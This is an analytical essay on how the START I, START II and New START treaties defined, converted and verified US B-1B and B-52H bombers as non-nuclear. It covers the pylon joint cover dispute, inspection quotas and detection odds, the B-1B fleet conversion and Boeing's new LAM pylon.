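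In May 1996 the United States announced that it was changing the pylon joint covers on all operational B-1Bs because engineers had found design deficiencies that made the existing ones unsafe. The new covers had a stronger bond and no soft sealant around the edge, and the circular ones had an open drain hole. The work would take about six months. Crews would normally have done it at the repair facility, but for safety reasons they would also do it at the operational bases.

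There is no reason to doubt the safety problem, but the solution weakened the American case. The covers were supposed to make the joints hard to restore outside a depot, yet crews at ordinary bases were now replacing them with new ones. The crews had no pylons or missiles there, so they were still far from being able to equip a bomber. But within a year or so, the covers that Russian inspectors had been able to examine in 1995 were being removed from the whole fleet.

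The published record gives only the American side, so Russia's exact objection has to be inferred from what the United States eventually offered. The objection clearly rested in part on the vague phrase about welding. If glued and riveted covers did not meet the requirement, Russia could argue that the B-1Bs were no longer distinguishable and should count as cruise missile carriers.

The United States had little room for that. According to Acronym Institute figures for 2005, its total was 5,966 warheads, 34 below the limit. Each reclassified B-1B would have added nine warheads, so reclassifying four would have put the United States over the limit.

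A statement to the JCIC in March 2004 set out the terms for resolving the issue. It describes the process step by step:

1. Crews take the covers off the aircraft.
2. They apply metal epoxy, a strong adhesive, to the covers and to the places where these will sit.
3. They put the covers back and fasten the oblong ones with rivets and the circular ones with bolts.
4. They paint over them.

The combination of bonding and fastening was to count as "a process equivalent to welding", a definition that described what the Air Force already did. It also confirmed that covers attached this way can be removed, because the process begins with removing the old ones.

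The United States offered to show Russia and the other parties every B-1 at every B-1 base. It would send a schedule within 30 days. The inspections would begin within 60 days of the schedule's receipt and finish within another 90 days. At each base, American personnel would first explain how they had replaced the covers and account for any absent aircraft, which inspectors could see on a later visit.

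None of this would count against the other side's inspection quota. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* gives that quota as 15 data update inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility, so the concession was useful.

The United States also promised to send a diplomatic note giving notice of any future change to the covers and the reasons for it. It would send the note before the work or, if flight safety made that impossible, as soon as possible afterward. Flight safety was the reason for the 1996 change, so the exception could have covered that case, which the promise was meant to keep from happening again.

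In a separate, unilateral statement, the United States repeated that if it ever restored the pylon joints, it would do so only at a major repair facility. It added that the B-1 no longer had a nuclear role and that there were no plans to give it one. The two sides had spent years arguing about whether the bomber was properly sealed to prevent it from carrying nuclear cruise missiles. This still mattered because the treaty counted aircraft by their equipment, whatever their mission.

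### Function, visibility, cost and notice

| Feature | Does it bear on the function? | Who can see it? | What would undoing it cost? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blade antenna | Doubtful | Inspectors; perhaps satellites | Probably nothing, if a carrier can do without the antenna | Not if the carrier has no antenna either |
| Bulkhead in its original position | Yes; the bay is about 1.7 m too short | Inspectors, with the doors open | Part of the estimated 11.5 to 13.5 days, plus special equipment | At the next inspection; satellites might show unusual traffic to a depot |
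| Bay doors of 4.56 m | Only as a measure of the bay behind them | Inspectors under the aircraft | Part of the work on the bulkhead | At the next inspection, by measuring |
| Covered pylon joints | Yes; no pylon can attach | Inspectors under the aircraft | The rest of the 11.5 to 13.5 days | At the next inspection, if they recognise the approved cover |

The bulkhead and the covers both block the missiles, but the bulkhead is the better distinguishing feature. A 6.3 m missile cannot fit in a 4.56 m bay, and the 2004 statements record no disagreement about that. Judging the covers requires interpretation, because the parties had not written down whether they considered epoxy and rivets equivalent to welding. An inspector who found an unfamiliar cover in 1996 would have had trouble telling a safety repair from the first step of a conversion.

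All the features that determined the B-1B's category had to be checked by inspection. A Russian analyst would have learned almost nothing about that category from a photograph of the aircraft from above, whereas a Soviet analyst in the 1980s could identify a B-52G cruise missile carrier from a photograph of its wings.

### The separate procedure for non-nuclear bombers

A B-1B with all these features still counted as a nuclear bomber. To take it out of the count while keeping it in service, the United States would have had to use the conversion procedure in Section VI of START I's protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The protocol sets three standards, depending on what the owner wants the aircraft to become:

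- To stop being a cruise missile carrier, a bomber must have bays and external joints that cannot carry long-range nuclear ALCMs.
- To become non-nuclear, it must have bays and joints that cannot carry any nuclear weapons.
- To become a training aircraft, or a "former heavy bomber" such as a tanker, it must be unable to carry any air-to-surface weapons at all.

The owner could choose the method but had to do the work at a declared conversion or elimination facility, where the other side could inspect the result.

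The procedure did not suit the B-1B. START I's definitions allowed a heavy bomber to become non-nuclear only if it was "non-modern", meaning that the first bomber of its type had arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. The first B-1B reached its base in mid-1985, so the type did not qualify until mid-1995. Even then, the limit of 75 non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers was too low to convert the whole fleet of about 95. The treaty also banned reconversion, so the change would have been permanent.

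In return, the United States would have gained one warhead and one place under the ceiling for missiles and bombers for each aircraft. It did not need the places, since in 2005 it had 1,225 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 1,600. This may be why the Air Force left the B-1B in the nuclear count after its nuclear mission ended.

Conversion to non-nuclear use would also have required a different kind of evidence than the bulkhead. A long-range cruise missile is much longer than a bomb, so a bay can be too short for the missile and still be useful. A B83 nuclear bomb is only slightly longer than an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb, so a bay too short for the B83 would be nearly useless for ordinary bombs. The owner would have to change the racks, connectors and wiring instead, which are much harder for an inspector to judge than the length of a bay door.

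## How START II and New START let a bomber leave the nuclear count

START II (1993) and New START (2010) set easier terms than START I for removing a nuclear bomber from the count while keeping it flying. START II would have let a country reassign a bomber to a conventional role without altering its weapons bays, relying instead on rules about where the aircraft was based and what its crews practised. New START again required physical changes, but it let the country choose them and let the other side inspect only a small sample of the converted bombers.

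### START II: a new role for an unaltered bomber

Article IV of START II let each side have up to 100 bombers "reoriented" to a conventional role at any one time. The owner had to give 90 days' notice but did not have to modify the weapons bays or pylons, because "no conversion procedures shall be required".

The exemption mattered far more than it would have under START I, because START II counted every nuclear weapon a bomber was equipped to carry. Assuming 16 weapons per aircraft, 95 B-1Bs would have taken up 1,520 of the 3,500 warheads the treaty allowed. Reorienting the whole fleet would have reduced that to zero.

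Only bombers that had never counted as carriers of long-range nuclear ALCMs were eligible for reorientation. The B-1B met this condition, and the whole fleet fit under the cap of 100. B-52Hs equipped for cruise missiles did not qualify. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) describes reorientation as additional to the right to convert bombers under START I, so a country could have used both.

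The treaty restricted how the owner could use the aircraft instead of requiring their conversion. As under START I, the owner had to keep them at separate bases from nuclear bombers, at least 100 km from any store of nuclear weapons for bombers. Reoriented bombers could fly only non-nuclear missions. They could not take part in nuclear exercises, and their crews could not train for nuclear missions.

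Each side could check the basing rule fairly well by satellite, since bombers are large and usually parked outdoors. Training is much harder to monitor, because crews can rehearse much of a nuclear mission in a classroom or simulator. Yet the ban on training may have done more than the 100 km rule to slow a return to nuclear missions. A truck can carry bombs 100 km in a few hours, but a squadron that had not practised nuclear procedures for years would have to relearn them and regain its certification.

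Reoriented bombers also had to look different from other bombers of their type. The difference had to be observable by satellite and visible during inspection, which was stricter than START I's rule, but it did not have to be related to the bomber's function. A pair of fairings like those on the B-52G would have been enough, so START II in effect returned to SALT II's externally observable difference.

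A country that reoriented only some bombers of a type had to exhibit one of the reoriented aircraft in the open to show how it differed from the nuclear ones. It did not have to do this if it reoriented every bomber of the type, because no nuclear ones remained for comparison.

### The right to go back

START I banned the reconversion of non-nuclear bombers. START II allowed an owner to return a reoriented bomber to a nuclear role after giving 90 days' notice through diplomatic channels, but the owner could not reorient that bomber again afterward.

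To enforce the one-time rule, the treaty required a returned bomber to look different both from bombers that were still reoriented and from those that had never been reoriented. Otherwise a country could have passed off a returned bomber as one that could still be reoriented. A fleet could therefore have had three groups of bombers that looked different but had identical weapons bays.

Lawfully returning a bomber to nuclear service would also have put its weapons back in the count, so the owner would have needed room for them under the limit. The danger was that the owner might return bombers without notice. The aircraft would have needed no repairs, so the other side would have had to rely for warning on seeing bombers or nuclear weapons move, or on learning that crews had resumed nuclear training.

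The treaty was much more demanding about missile silos than about bombers. Russia could keep 90 of its 154 silos for the SS-18, its largest missile, and use them for a smaller one. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Russia had to convert them by procedures designed to make reconversion difficult, and the United States had the right to inspect the conversions. The rules for bombers were probably looser because bombers are too slow for a surprise attack, so their unexpected return to nuclear missions seemed less dangerous.

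START II never entered into force, so neither side reoriented a bomber under these rules.

### New START's procedure

New START required a converted bomber to be unable to use nuclear weapons and distinguishable from the nuclear bombers of its type. The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's rules for conversion and elimination "far less demanding" than START I's.

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary for the Senate, explains how a conversion was supposed to proceed:

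1. Within the first 20 days of each year, the owner tells the other side how many weapons of each type it plans to convert or eliminate that year.
2. At least 30 days before work starts on a bomber, the owner gives notice that it intends to convert it.
3. The work begins, either at a declared facility or wherever the bomber happens to be. Within five days, the owner sends a second notice, which names the method.
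4. Within five days of finishing, the owner sends a third notice. It moves the bomber to a viewing site, where the other side has 30 days to inspect it. The owner may not fly the bomber during this time.
5. If this is the first bomber of its type to undergo conversion, the owner also holds an exhibition, and the parties record the distinguishing features.
6. Inspectors look for those features on other converted bombers, and on later visits they check that the features are still there.

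The owner could modify the weapons bays and the external attachments for pylons, modify the launcher assemblies that hold and release the weapons, or devise its own method.

The word "attachments" was a deliberate change from START I, which referred only to the joints. According to the American analysis, the broader term allows the owner to modify other aspects of the attachment and leave the joint as it is. This avoided another argument over whether glue and rivets were equivalent to welding. But an inspector can see a covered joint from underneath the aircraft, and may not be able to see a change to a connector or a cable.

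The option of modifying launcher assemblies raises a similar problem. Crews can remove some launchers, such as the rotary launcher in a bomb bay, from the aircraft. If an owner modified only the launcher, a crew could undo the conversion by installing an unmodified one. The requirement that the bomber itself be incapable of employing nuclear weapons should rule this out, but the owner then has to ensure that the aircraft cannot accept an unmodified launcher.

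### Who decides whether a conversion is good enough

New START's one general condition on the conversion method was that the other side "can confirm the results". This could mean that a competent inspector, with the access the treaty provides, could tell that the bomber cannot employ nuclear weapons. It could also mean that the other side must be satisfied, in which case a Russian objection would be enough to show that an American conversion had failed.

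The rules for methods the owner designed support the first reading. The owner could wait until the notice in step 3 to describe the method, so the other side might not learn of it until after the work had begun. The other side could then ask questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), New START's successor to the JCIC. If asked, the owner had to discuss and demonstrate the method there, using descriptions, diagrams, drawings or photographs, or on the aircraft if both sides agreed. The BCC would then record the method for use on other bombers of the type.

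According to the American analysis, however, the owner "would not be obligated to delay the use of the new procedures" in the meantime. A state had 15 days just to reply to a request for a BCC session, so an owner working quickly could start converting several bombers before the two sides met.

This is the American government's interpretation, written to explain the treaty to the US Senate. It fits the structure of the rules, which provide for discussion but give the other side no veto. But it leaves the confirmation clause rather weak, because the owner must use a method whose results the other side can confirm, yet can keep converting bombers if the other side says it cannot confirm the results. Russia later raised this problem over the B-52H.

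Article VIII of the treaty had a similar gap. A state had to take steps to build confidence, such as giving information in advance, only if it decided that its own actions might lead to an "ambiguous situation". A state with concerns about the other side's actions had to raise them in the BCC.

An owner had a practical reason to cooperate. It converted bombers to remove them from the count, and if the other side rejected the conversions, the two would disagree about whether the owner was within the treaty's limits. Explaining the work or adding a clearer feature would often be easier than having that argument.

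### Confirming the first bomber, and the thirtieth

An inspection at the viewing site could last up to 12 hours, or 20 if the inspectors and their escorts agreed to extend it. A team had no more than ten members. They could look and take measurements, but only the host could take photographs. If a question about an object remained unresolved, the host had to photograph the object at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a copy with the inspection report.

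These visits were Type Two inspections, a category that also covered missile storage sites, test ranges, eliminated silos and other places without deployed weapons. Each side could make eight Type Two inspections a year, with no more than two at the same facility.

Suppose an owner converts 30 bombers at one facility, spaced evenly over a year. Each bomber spends 30 days at the viewing site, so two or three are there at any time. Two visits would let inspectors see about five of the 30, and the rest would return to service without being inspected at the site.

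The treaty dealt with this problem for solid-fuelled missiles and mobile launchers. An owner eliminating them had to collect them in batches twice a year, so that two visits could cover at least half of the year's total. The treaty did not require this for converted bombers, although an owner could have done the same voluntarily.

Because inspectors would miss many individual conversions, much depended on the exhibition of the first bomber. Exhibitions did not count against any quota and could last as long as necessary. However, the owner chose the time and place and would naturally present a bomber on which the work had gone well. The exhibition could show that the method worked on that aircraft, but inspectors would have to check later whether the owner had done the same work on the next 29.

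The treaty's database listed the distinguishing features, and the owner had to report any change to them within five days. The owner could still replace a feature, as the United States had done with the B-1B's pylon joint covers under START I, but inspectors would at least receive an updated description of what to look for.

The public received much less information. Inspectors could disclose what they had learned only if both governments consented. Each state could publish data about its own weapons but needed agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission to publish the other's detailed data. As a result, most of what outsiders can learn about a converted bomber comes from the country that converted it.

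New START also did not make conversion permanent. The American analysis describes later inspections as a check that the owner has not reconverted a weapon "without proper notification", which implies that the owner could reconvert one after giving notice. The owner would then have had to count the bomber again. This was more permissive than START II, which allowed a bomber to return to a nuclear role only once.

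### Converted and nuclear bombers at the same base

New START kept the earlier treaties' ban on basing conventional and nuclear bombers together, but an agreed statement attached to the treaty made an exception for bombers of the same type. The United States could keep nuclear and converted B-52Hs at the same base until it had converted the last nuclear one, and it told Russia during the negotiations that it planned to do so. Once a country had converted every bomber of a type, separate rules applied, which were written with the B-1B in mind.

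Keeping converted and nuclear bombers at the same base is convenient for an air force because the aircraft need the same mechanics, spare parts and hangars, but it removes a useful source of warning. Under START II, a country that wanted to use a conventional bomber for a nuclear mission would have had to move either the aircraft or the weapons, and a satellite might have photographed the move. At a shared base, the converted bombers may already be close to the nuclear weapons, and crews there routinely train for nuclear missions, so the alterations to the aircraft are almost the only barrier to using them for such a mission.

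To compensate, New START opened converted bombers at shared bases to Type One inspections, which covered bases with deployed nuclear forces. Each side could make ten a year, divided among missile, submarine and air bases, and could inspect no more than two bases twice in the same year. At an air base, inspectors could choose up to three nuclear bombers to check how many nuclear weapons were on board. At a shared base, they could also choose up to two converted bombers to confirm that they were still incapable of employing nuclear weapons.

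The host had little time to prepare a base for inspection. It learned at least 32 hours in advance that a team was coming, but the team could wait until four hours after arriving in the country to name the base. Within an hour of the time set for naming it, the host had to stop aircraft, including converted bombers, from leaving the base and halt work on their armaments. The inspectors had to reach the base within 24 hours and could then spend up to 30 hours there.

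### The chance of catching a restored bomber

How much would two aircraft per visit reveal? Suppose a shared base has 20 converted bombers and the owner has secretly restored four of them. The inspectors pick two at random. The chance that the first is still properly converted is 16 in 20. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 15 in 19. The chance of finding at least one restored bomber is therefore:

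1 − (16 × 15) / (20 × 19) = 1 − 240/380 ≈ 37 per cent

A second visit with a fresh random choice raises this to 60 per cent, because the chance of missing all four twice is about 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 per cent. The odds depend heavily on how many bombers the owner has restored:

| Restored bombers, out of 20 | Found in one visit | Found in two visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 35% |
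| 4 | 37% | 60% |
| 8 | 65% | 88% |

The treaty allowed at most two visits to one base in a year, and two visits used up a fifth of the annual quota. Inspectors could read the identification numbers to avoid bombers they had already checked. Checking four different aircraft over two visits raises the chance of finding at least one of the four restored bombers from 60 to 62 per cent. But an owner that noticed this habit could restore bombers that had just passed inspection, so a random choice is probably safer.

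The length of a violation affects the chance of discovery more than the method of choosing does. If the owner kept the four bombers restored for three years and inspectors visited twice a year, the chance of discovery would reach 94 per cent. An owner that restored them a few weeks before a crisis might face one visit or none. The inspections were therefore much better at discouraging a long-running violation than at warning of a sudden one.

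Four bombers would have added only four warheads to the owner's total under New START, but if they were B-52Hs with 20 cruise missiles each, they could have carried 80, about 5 per cent of the treaty's limit of 1,550. Few governments would risk a major treaty for that gain, especially with a 37 per cent chance of being caught at the next inspection. A government would gain more from a larger violation, but inspectors would be more likely to find it.

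The calculation assumes that the restored bombers are at the base when the inspectors arrive. An owner with more than a day's warning that a team was coming could send them elsewhere before knowing which base the team had chosen. The treaty discouraged this for nuclear bombers by letting inspectors go to another base, or go home without using up an inspection, if less than 70 per cent of those assigned to the base were present. Converted bombers did not count toward the 70 per cent. But the owner had to report visits of more than 24 hours by bombers of a type covered by the treaty, apparently including converted B-52Hs. The other side might therefore have noticed if the same few aircraft kept leaving just before inspections.

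The calculation also assumes that inspectors would recognise a restored bomber. If they had only an even chance of doing so, the probability of discovery would fall from 37 to 19 per cent for one visit, and from 60 to 35 per cent for two. It would fall to zero, however many visits they made, if the owner could restore the bomber's nuclear capability without disturbing any of the recorded features. The only protection against this is to record a feature that the owner has to remove or alter to use nuclear weapons.

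New START allowed inspections of some bombers in desert storage without relying on such features. The United States kept nuclear bombers awaiting conversion or elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, some of them sealed against dust, damp and sunlight. Russian inspectors could put their own seals on the weapons bays of these sealed aircraft and check on later visits that the seals were intact. A broken seal would show that someone had opened the bay, whatever they had done inside. Such seals cannot work on a bomber in service because its crew has to open the bays to drop conventional bombs.

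## The B-1B under New START: a whole fleet made conventional

By March 2011 the US Air Force had altered every B-1B so that it could neither mount nuclear cruise missiles externally nor arm nuclear weapons in its bays. The whole fleet was therefore removed from New START's count of nuclear bombers. Russia attended one exhibition of the converted aircraft and could then inspect up to three a year. Since the treaty lapsed in February 2026, Boeing has continued to develop a pylon for conventional weapons that attaches to six of the mounts built for the nuclear missiles.

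### The work on each aircraft

The B-1B lost its nuclear mission in 1994, but the Air Force did not start converting it for another 13 years. The U.S. Air Force's *B-1B Lancer*, an official fact sheet, dates the work from November 2007 to March 2011 and describes two steps:

1. Crews welded a metal cylindrical sleeve into the aft attachment point of each set of pylon attachments. The pylons for nuclear ALCMs would no longer fit.
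2. They removed two cable connectors from each of the three weapons bays. Only nuclear weapons used these connectors, which carried the pre-arm signal, an electrical signal that prepares a weapon for use.

The Air Force also destroyed the pylons. In Pawlyk (2017), *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes*, Master Sgt. Hudson mentions wire bundles instead of the fact sheet's connectors and does not mention welding, but he is probably describing the same job. The fact sheet specifically describes the welding, and Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, uses the same words. A welded sleeve also avoids the START I argument over glue and rivets.

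The sleeve mechanically blocks one kind of external pylon but does not affect the bays. A nuclear bomb might still fit on a rack in the bays, but without the electrical connectors it would not receive its pre-arm signal. Neither account explains what happened to any nuclear wiring that led to the external mounts, though this did not matter much while no pylon could attach there.

Inspectors could check both changes, but a satellite could not, because the sleeves are in attachment points on the underside of the aircraft and the connectors were inside the bays. An inspector had to know where a connector had been to notice that it was missing.

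The fact sheet lists 62 active B-1Bs and two test aircraft in 2016. If the fleet was about that size during the conversion, crews finished one or two aircraft a month. If the 62 B-1Bs had stayed nuclear, they would have counted toward New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so the conversion was well worth doing. The limit cannot have been the original reason for the work, because the Air Force began it more than two years before the treaty was signed.

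### One exhibition for the whole fleet

New START's First Agreed Statement set special rules for the B-1B. The United States had to hold an exhibition within a year of the treaty's entry into force to show how a converted B-1B differed from a nuclear one. The parties would record the distinguishing features. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that any B-1B converted before the exhibition would then count as non-nuclear if it had those features.

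This spared the Air Force from holding all 62 aircraft at a viewing site for the usual 30 days each, a combined 1,860 days on the ground. Only B-1Bs converted after the exhibition had to wait there, and the programme ended in the same month as the exhibition, so few, if any, can have done so.

The United States held the exhibition on 18 March 2011 at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, according to a Russian news agency report in SpaceWar's *Russia And US Begin Data Exchange Under New START* (2011). New START had been in force for six weeks, and regular inspections did not begin until 6 April, so the Russians saw the finished conversion before they could visit any B-1B base under the treaty.

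The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance said in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) that the exhibition had demonstrated that B-1Bs could no longer employ nuclear weapons. It added that the bombers no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. The Air Force fact sheet is a little misleading in describing the B-1B as "considered" a nuclear bomber until 2007, because the conversion work only began that year.

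Russia's response is harder to establish. Inspectors' findings were confidential, and the American statement gives only the American conclusion. The bureau called the treaty's first year "positive and pragmatic", and both countries used all 18 of their inspections in 2011. Russia's public objection in 2018 was about the B-52H. Russia therefore probably accepted the B-1B's conversion, or at least did not think it worth a public dispute, but this is inferred from the lack of a public objection to it.

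### Three aircraft a year

Once every B-1B at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota and Dyess Air Force Base in Texas had been converted, the United States was to notify Russia that the two bases had been "eliminated". Both bases stayed open; "eliminated" meant only that they left the treaty's list of active nuclear facilities and became "formerly declared facilities", which Russia could still inspect under tighter limits.

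Russia could make one visit a year in total, to either base, and choose up to three B-1Bs to check for the recorded features. The visit counted toward its Type Two quota. In 2017 Kenneth Vantiger, an arms control analyst at Global Strike Command, told Pawlyk that the inspectors, who came in groups of ten, alternated between the bases.

How likely was such a visit to find a violation? Suppose each base has 30 B-1Bs, and the United States has secretly restored four at one of them. If the inspectors go to that base and pick three aircraft at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

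1 − (26 × 25 × 24) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 36 per cent

But the inspectors do not know which base to visit. If they choose by tossing a coin, the chance falls to 18 per cent a year, or about 45 per cent over three years. At the mixed B-52H base in the earlier example, which inspectors could visit twice a year, the three-year chance was 94 per cent.

Alternating between the bases made the visits more predictable. After a visit to Ellsworth, the United States could expect the next one to be at Dyess, so it could have restored aircraft at Ellsworth with little fear of an inspection for well over a year. Russia was free to break the pattern, which was some deterrent, but choosing the base at random would still have been safer.

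The visits also ended early, when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Even if Russia had inspected three different aircraft every year from 2012 to 2019, it would have seen only 24.

### Why converting every aircraft makes checking easier

The B-1B's rules gave inspectors a much lower chance of picking the right aircraft than the rules for a mixed fleet did. They were probably still adequate, because a violation would have been harder to hide in other ways.

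After 2011 no B-1B was supposed to have nuclear equipment. A nuclear pylon on any B-1B, or the old connectors back in one bay, would have been a violation unless the United States had given notice of a reconversion, and an analyst would not have needed to identify the individual aircraft. In a mixed fleet such as the B-52H, nuclear equipment is suspicious only on a converted bomber, so an analyst who photographs a B-52H with nuclear cruise missiles under its wings has to work out which aircraft it is.

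The same is true of the equipment and people that support the aircraft. A nuclear bomber needs pylons or racks, loading equipment, test sets, trained crews and certified maintenance staff. A mixed base legitimately has all of these for its nuclear aircraft, and the owner could use them for a converted one. The B-1B force had no legitimate use for any of them. To restore four B-1Bs, the Air Force would have had to make new pylons or connectors, retrain people who had not practised a nuclear mission since the 1990s, and explain the activity if Russian intelligence noticed it, which might have happened even if inspectors missed the aircraft.

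Converting the whole type also simplified the treaty's paperwork. With no nuclear B-1Bs left, the rule that converted bombers must be distinguishable from nuclear ones had no purpose for the type. The B-1B no longer appeared in the treaty's database. If a B-1B was at another base during a Type One inspection, the inspectors had no right to examine it.

One drawback was that Russian inspectors no longer had a nuclear B-1B for comparison. An inspector looking into an attachment point in 2019 had to rely on what the two sides had recorded in 2011. If that record was vague about what a proper sleeve looked like, the inspector could not resolve the doubt by examining an unconverted aircraft.

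The First Agreed Statement would have applied to any other type that either country converted completely. The B-1B was the easy case for the United States because it had already lost its nuclear mission. The Air Force still needed the B-52H as a nuclear bomber, so it planned to convert only part of that fleet.

### "Anything is possible with money and time"

In 2017 Air Force officials told Pawlyk that the B-1B would never be a nuclear-capable bomber again. Vantiger called the cost of restoring that capability "a moot point". When asked whether it was impossible, he replied that "anything is possible with money and time" but that the government was not looking to do it. A later government could change that policy.

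According to the U.S. Department of Defense, American officials gave Russia detailed information in 1999 on the effort needed to return the B-1 fleet to a nuclear role. That effort has presumably grown since, because the sleeves were installed and the connectors removed after that date.

The cost of reconverting the B-1B may still be small. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, thought in 2017 that the cost of fitting the aircraft for nuclear weapons would be "relatively minimal". He saw the main obstacle as the B-1B's difficulty in getting through modern air defences, which he thought would cost at least $2–3 billion to fix. If he was right, the main protection against reconversion was that a nuclear B-1B would not have been very useful.

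That argument is much stronger for bombs than for cruise missiles. An aircraft has to fly close to its target to drop a bomb, but it can launch a long-range missile from outside the defended area, which is why the United States put ALCMs on the aging B-52. An external pylon for long-range missiles therefore makes a B-1B without new defences more useful, whether the missiles are nuclear or conventional.

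### The external-carriage demonstration

The Air Force had already tested more of the B-1B's old capacity while New START was in force. In a demonstration described by Air Force Global Strike Command, crews moved the bulkhead between the forward and intermediate bays, lengthening the intermediate bay from 180 to 269 inches (4.57 to 6.83 m). The Air Force also showed that the aircraft could still carry weapons on six of its eight external hard points.

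A 6.83 m bay is about half a metre longer than a nuclear ALCM. Under START I, the same changes to an operational B-1B would have given Russia good grounds to count it as a cruise missile carrier.

Under New START they had no such effect. What mattered under the treaty was whether the bomber could employ nuclear weapons, not how long its bays were. Lt. Col. Dominic Ross, who managed the B-1B programme at the command, said that the expanded capability would be conventional only and would keep the aircraft compliant. That was a reasonable reading of the treaty, provided the electrical changes were still in place. But it made compliance depend more heavily on the absence of connectors and wires, which is the hardest thing to check.

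If the parties had recorded the sleeves as a distinguishing feature in 2011, the United States could not have removed them from an operational aircraft without reporting the change. Ross's remark that the hard points could "still" carry weapons suggests that the sleeves did not obstruct them, but Global Strike Command's account does not settle this. It is also unclear whether Russia ever raised the demonstration with the United States.

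### The Load Adaptable Modular pylon

Boeing's Load Adaptable Modular (LAM) pylon is meant to make external carriage routine. It attaches to six existing hard points that were "originally intended" for the nuclear ALCM, according to Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026). The United States had probably built its nuclear pylons for these same six, since two missiles on each would fill every external place except the two that never had pylons.

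*Boeing Secures Contract to Equip B-1B Bomber with New Pylons* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that each LAM pylon can hold two weapons of the 2,000-pound (900 kg) class or one of more than 5,000 pounds (2,270 kg). A B-1B that carries 24 conventional cruise missiles internally could then carry 12 more outside, an increase of 50 per cent, which matches Boeing's estimate. *B-1B Bomber's New External Pylons Clear Critical Design Review* (D'Urso, 2026) states that the pylons will double the payload, which seems too high by this measure.

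A nuclear ALCM weighs a little over 3,000 pounds, well within what one of these pylons can hold. So the pylon restores the mechanical part of what the Air Force gave up outside the aircraft, but it does not by itself restore the rest:

| What the conversion or the end of the nuclear mission took away | What the LAM pylon changes |
|---|---|
| A mount for heavy weapons outside the aircraft | Restores it at six of the eight hard points |
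| Pylons built for nuclear cruise missiles | Replaces them with a design for conventional weapons |
| The pre-arm signal in the weapons bays | Nothing |
| Nuclear certification and trained crews | Nothing |

Boeing's description does not mention the welded sleeves. The company may have designed the pylon to fit around them, in which case an inspector would still find the sleeves in place, but they would no longer stop the bomber from carrying a heavy missile there. Alternatively, the Air Force may have to remove the sleeves to install the pylon, which would undo one of the two steps of the conversion.

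Either way, the electrical connections would become the main difference between a conventional pylon and a nuclear one. The LAM pylon needs wiring to communicate with conventional missiles and release them. An inspector could easily see the pylon but would have trouble telling from the outside whether it could also pass a pre-arm signal. Under START I, an inspector could reject an aircraft for having uncovered pylon joints, without knowing anything about its wiring.

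Software makes this harder still, since some of the work of adding any modern weapon now leaves no mark on the airframe. In 2017 an Air Force officer told Pawlyk that crews were about to test a new anti-ship missile on the B-1B without physically modifying any aircraft, because the change was "part of a software update". A nuclear weapon would need much more than that, including hardware the Air Force has removed.

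### Where the pylon stands

Boeing designed the pylon with its own money and had built four by 2023, before the Air Force had a requirement for it. Flight tests began at Edwards Air Force Base in California in early 2024, about four years after Russian inspectors had last visited a B-1B base. The Air Force awarded Boeing a contract for the pylons in 2025.

The Aviationist gives the pylon's budget as $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and $68.7 million for 2026, while The War Zone's *B-1B To Finally Get New External Pylons Drastically Expanding Missile Carriage Potential* reports a request of just over $50 million for 2026. The 2026 figures may cover different budget lines. Both articles describe the pylon as insurance against problems or delays with the B-21, the stealth bomber that is to replace the B-1B.

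In April 2026 the Air Force showed a B-1B carrying a hypersonic missile, the AGM-183, for the first time. Boeing announced in May that the pylon had passed its preliminary design review, and on 17 November that it had passed its critical design review. The critical design review confirms that a design is mature enough to go ahead. The next stage, according to D'Urso, is to prepare hardware and software for manufacture, integration and testing. The pylon is therefore not yet in regular service.

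Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force to extend service of B-1, B-2 bombers, official says* that the Air Force plans to keep the B-1B flying for longer than expected. The Air Force therefore now has more reason to invest in the aircraft. B-1 pilots will be among the first to fly the B-21, which is designed to carry nuclear weapons. If those pilots train for nuclear missions, the Air Force will again have people who know both the B-1B and the nuclear role.

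In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a report on the feasibility of restoring the B-1B's nuclear capability, in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The full committee kept the requirement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The proposal would not order the Air Force to change any aircraft.

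The draft set a deadline of December 2026. *Boeing, USAF Conduct Preliminary Design Review of LAM Pylon for B-1B* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the draft asked for a description of the "structural, electronic, software, and weapons-integration modifications" the B-1B would need, and an assessment of which current and planned nuclear bombs and cruise missiles it could carry. The pylon would provide part of the structural modifications. The study would also have to include a cost estimate for the remaining changes, which Vantiger had declined to give in 2017.

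## The B-52H: what was removed and what was visible

Between 2015 and early 2017, the US Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs so that they could no longer employ nuclear weapons. Crews removed a few hard-to-see electrical parts from inside each aircraft that were essential to the nuclear mission. They also removed a pair of small fins from the outside, which were easy to see but made no difference to a B-52H's ability to carry nuclear missiles.

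### Why the B-52H was harder than the B-1B

Unlike the B-1B, the B-52H still had a nuclear mission, so the Air Force could convert only part of the fleet. It wanted the converted aircraft to lose only their nuclear capability. In 2011 Gen. Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that there was a good way to convert the bombers and keep them fit for conventional missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

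That ruled out the most solid part of the B-1B conversion, the welded sleeves that kept nuclear missile pylons off the aircraft. The B-1B carried its conventional weapons inside and could do without the external mounts. A B-52H carries 12 of its 20 cruise missiles under its wings, and the same launch equipment can hold conventional weapons, according to Army Recognition's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bomber flies near Venezuela* (2025). Blocking the pylons would have taken away much of the aircraft's conventional load.

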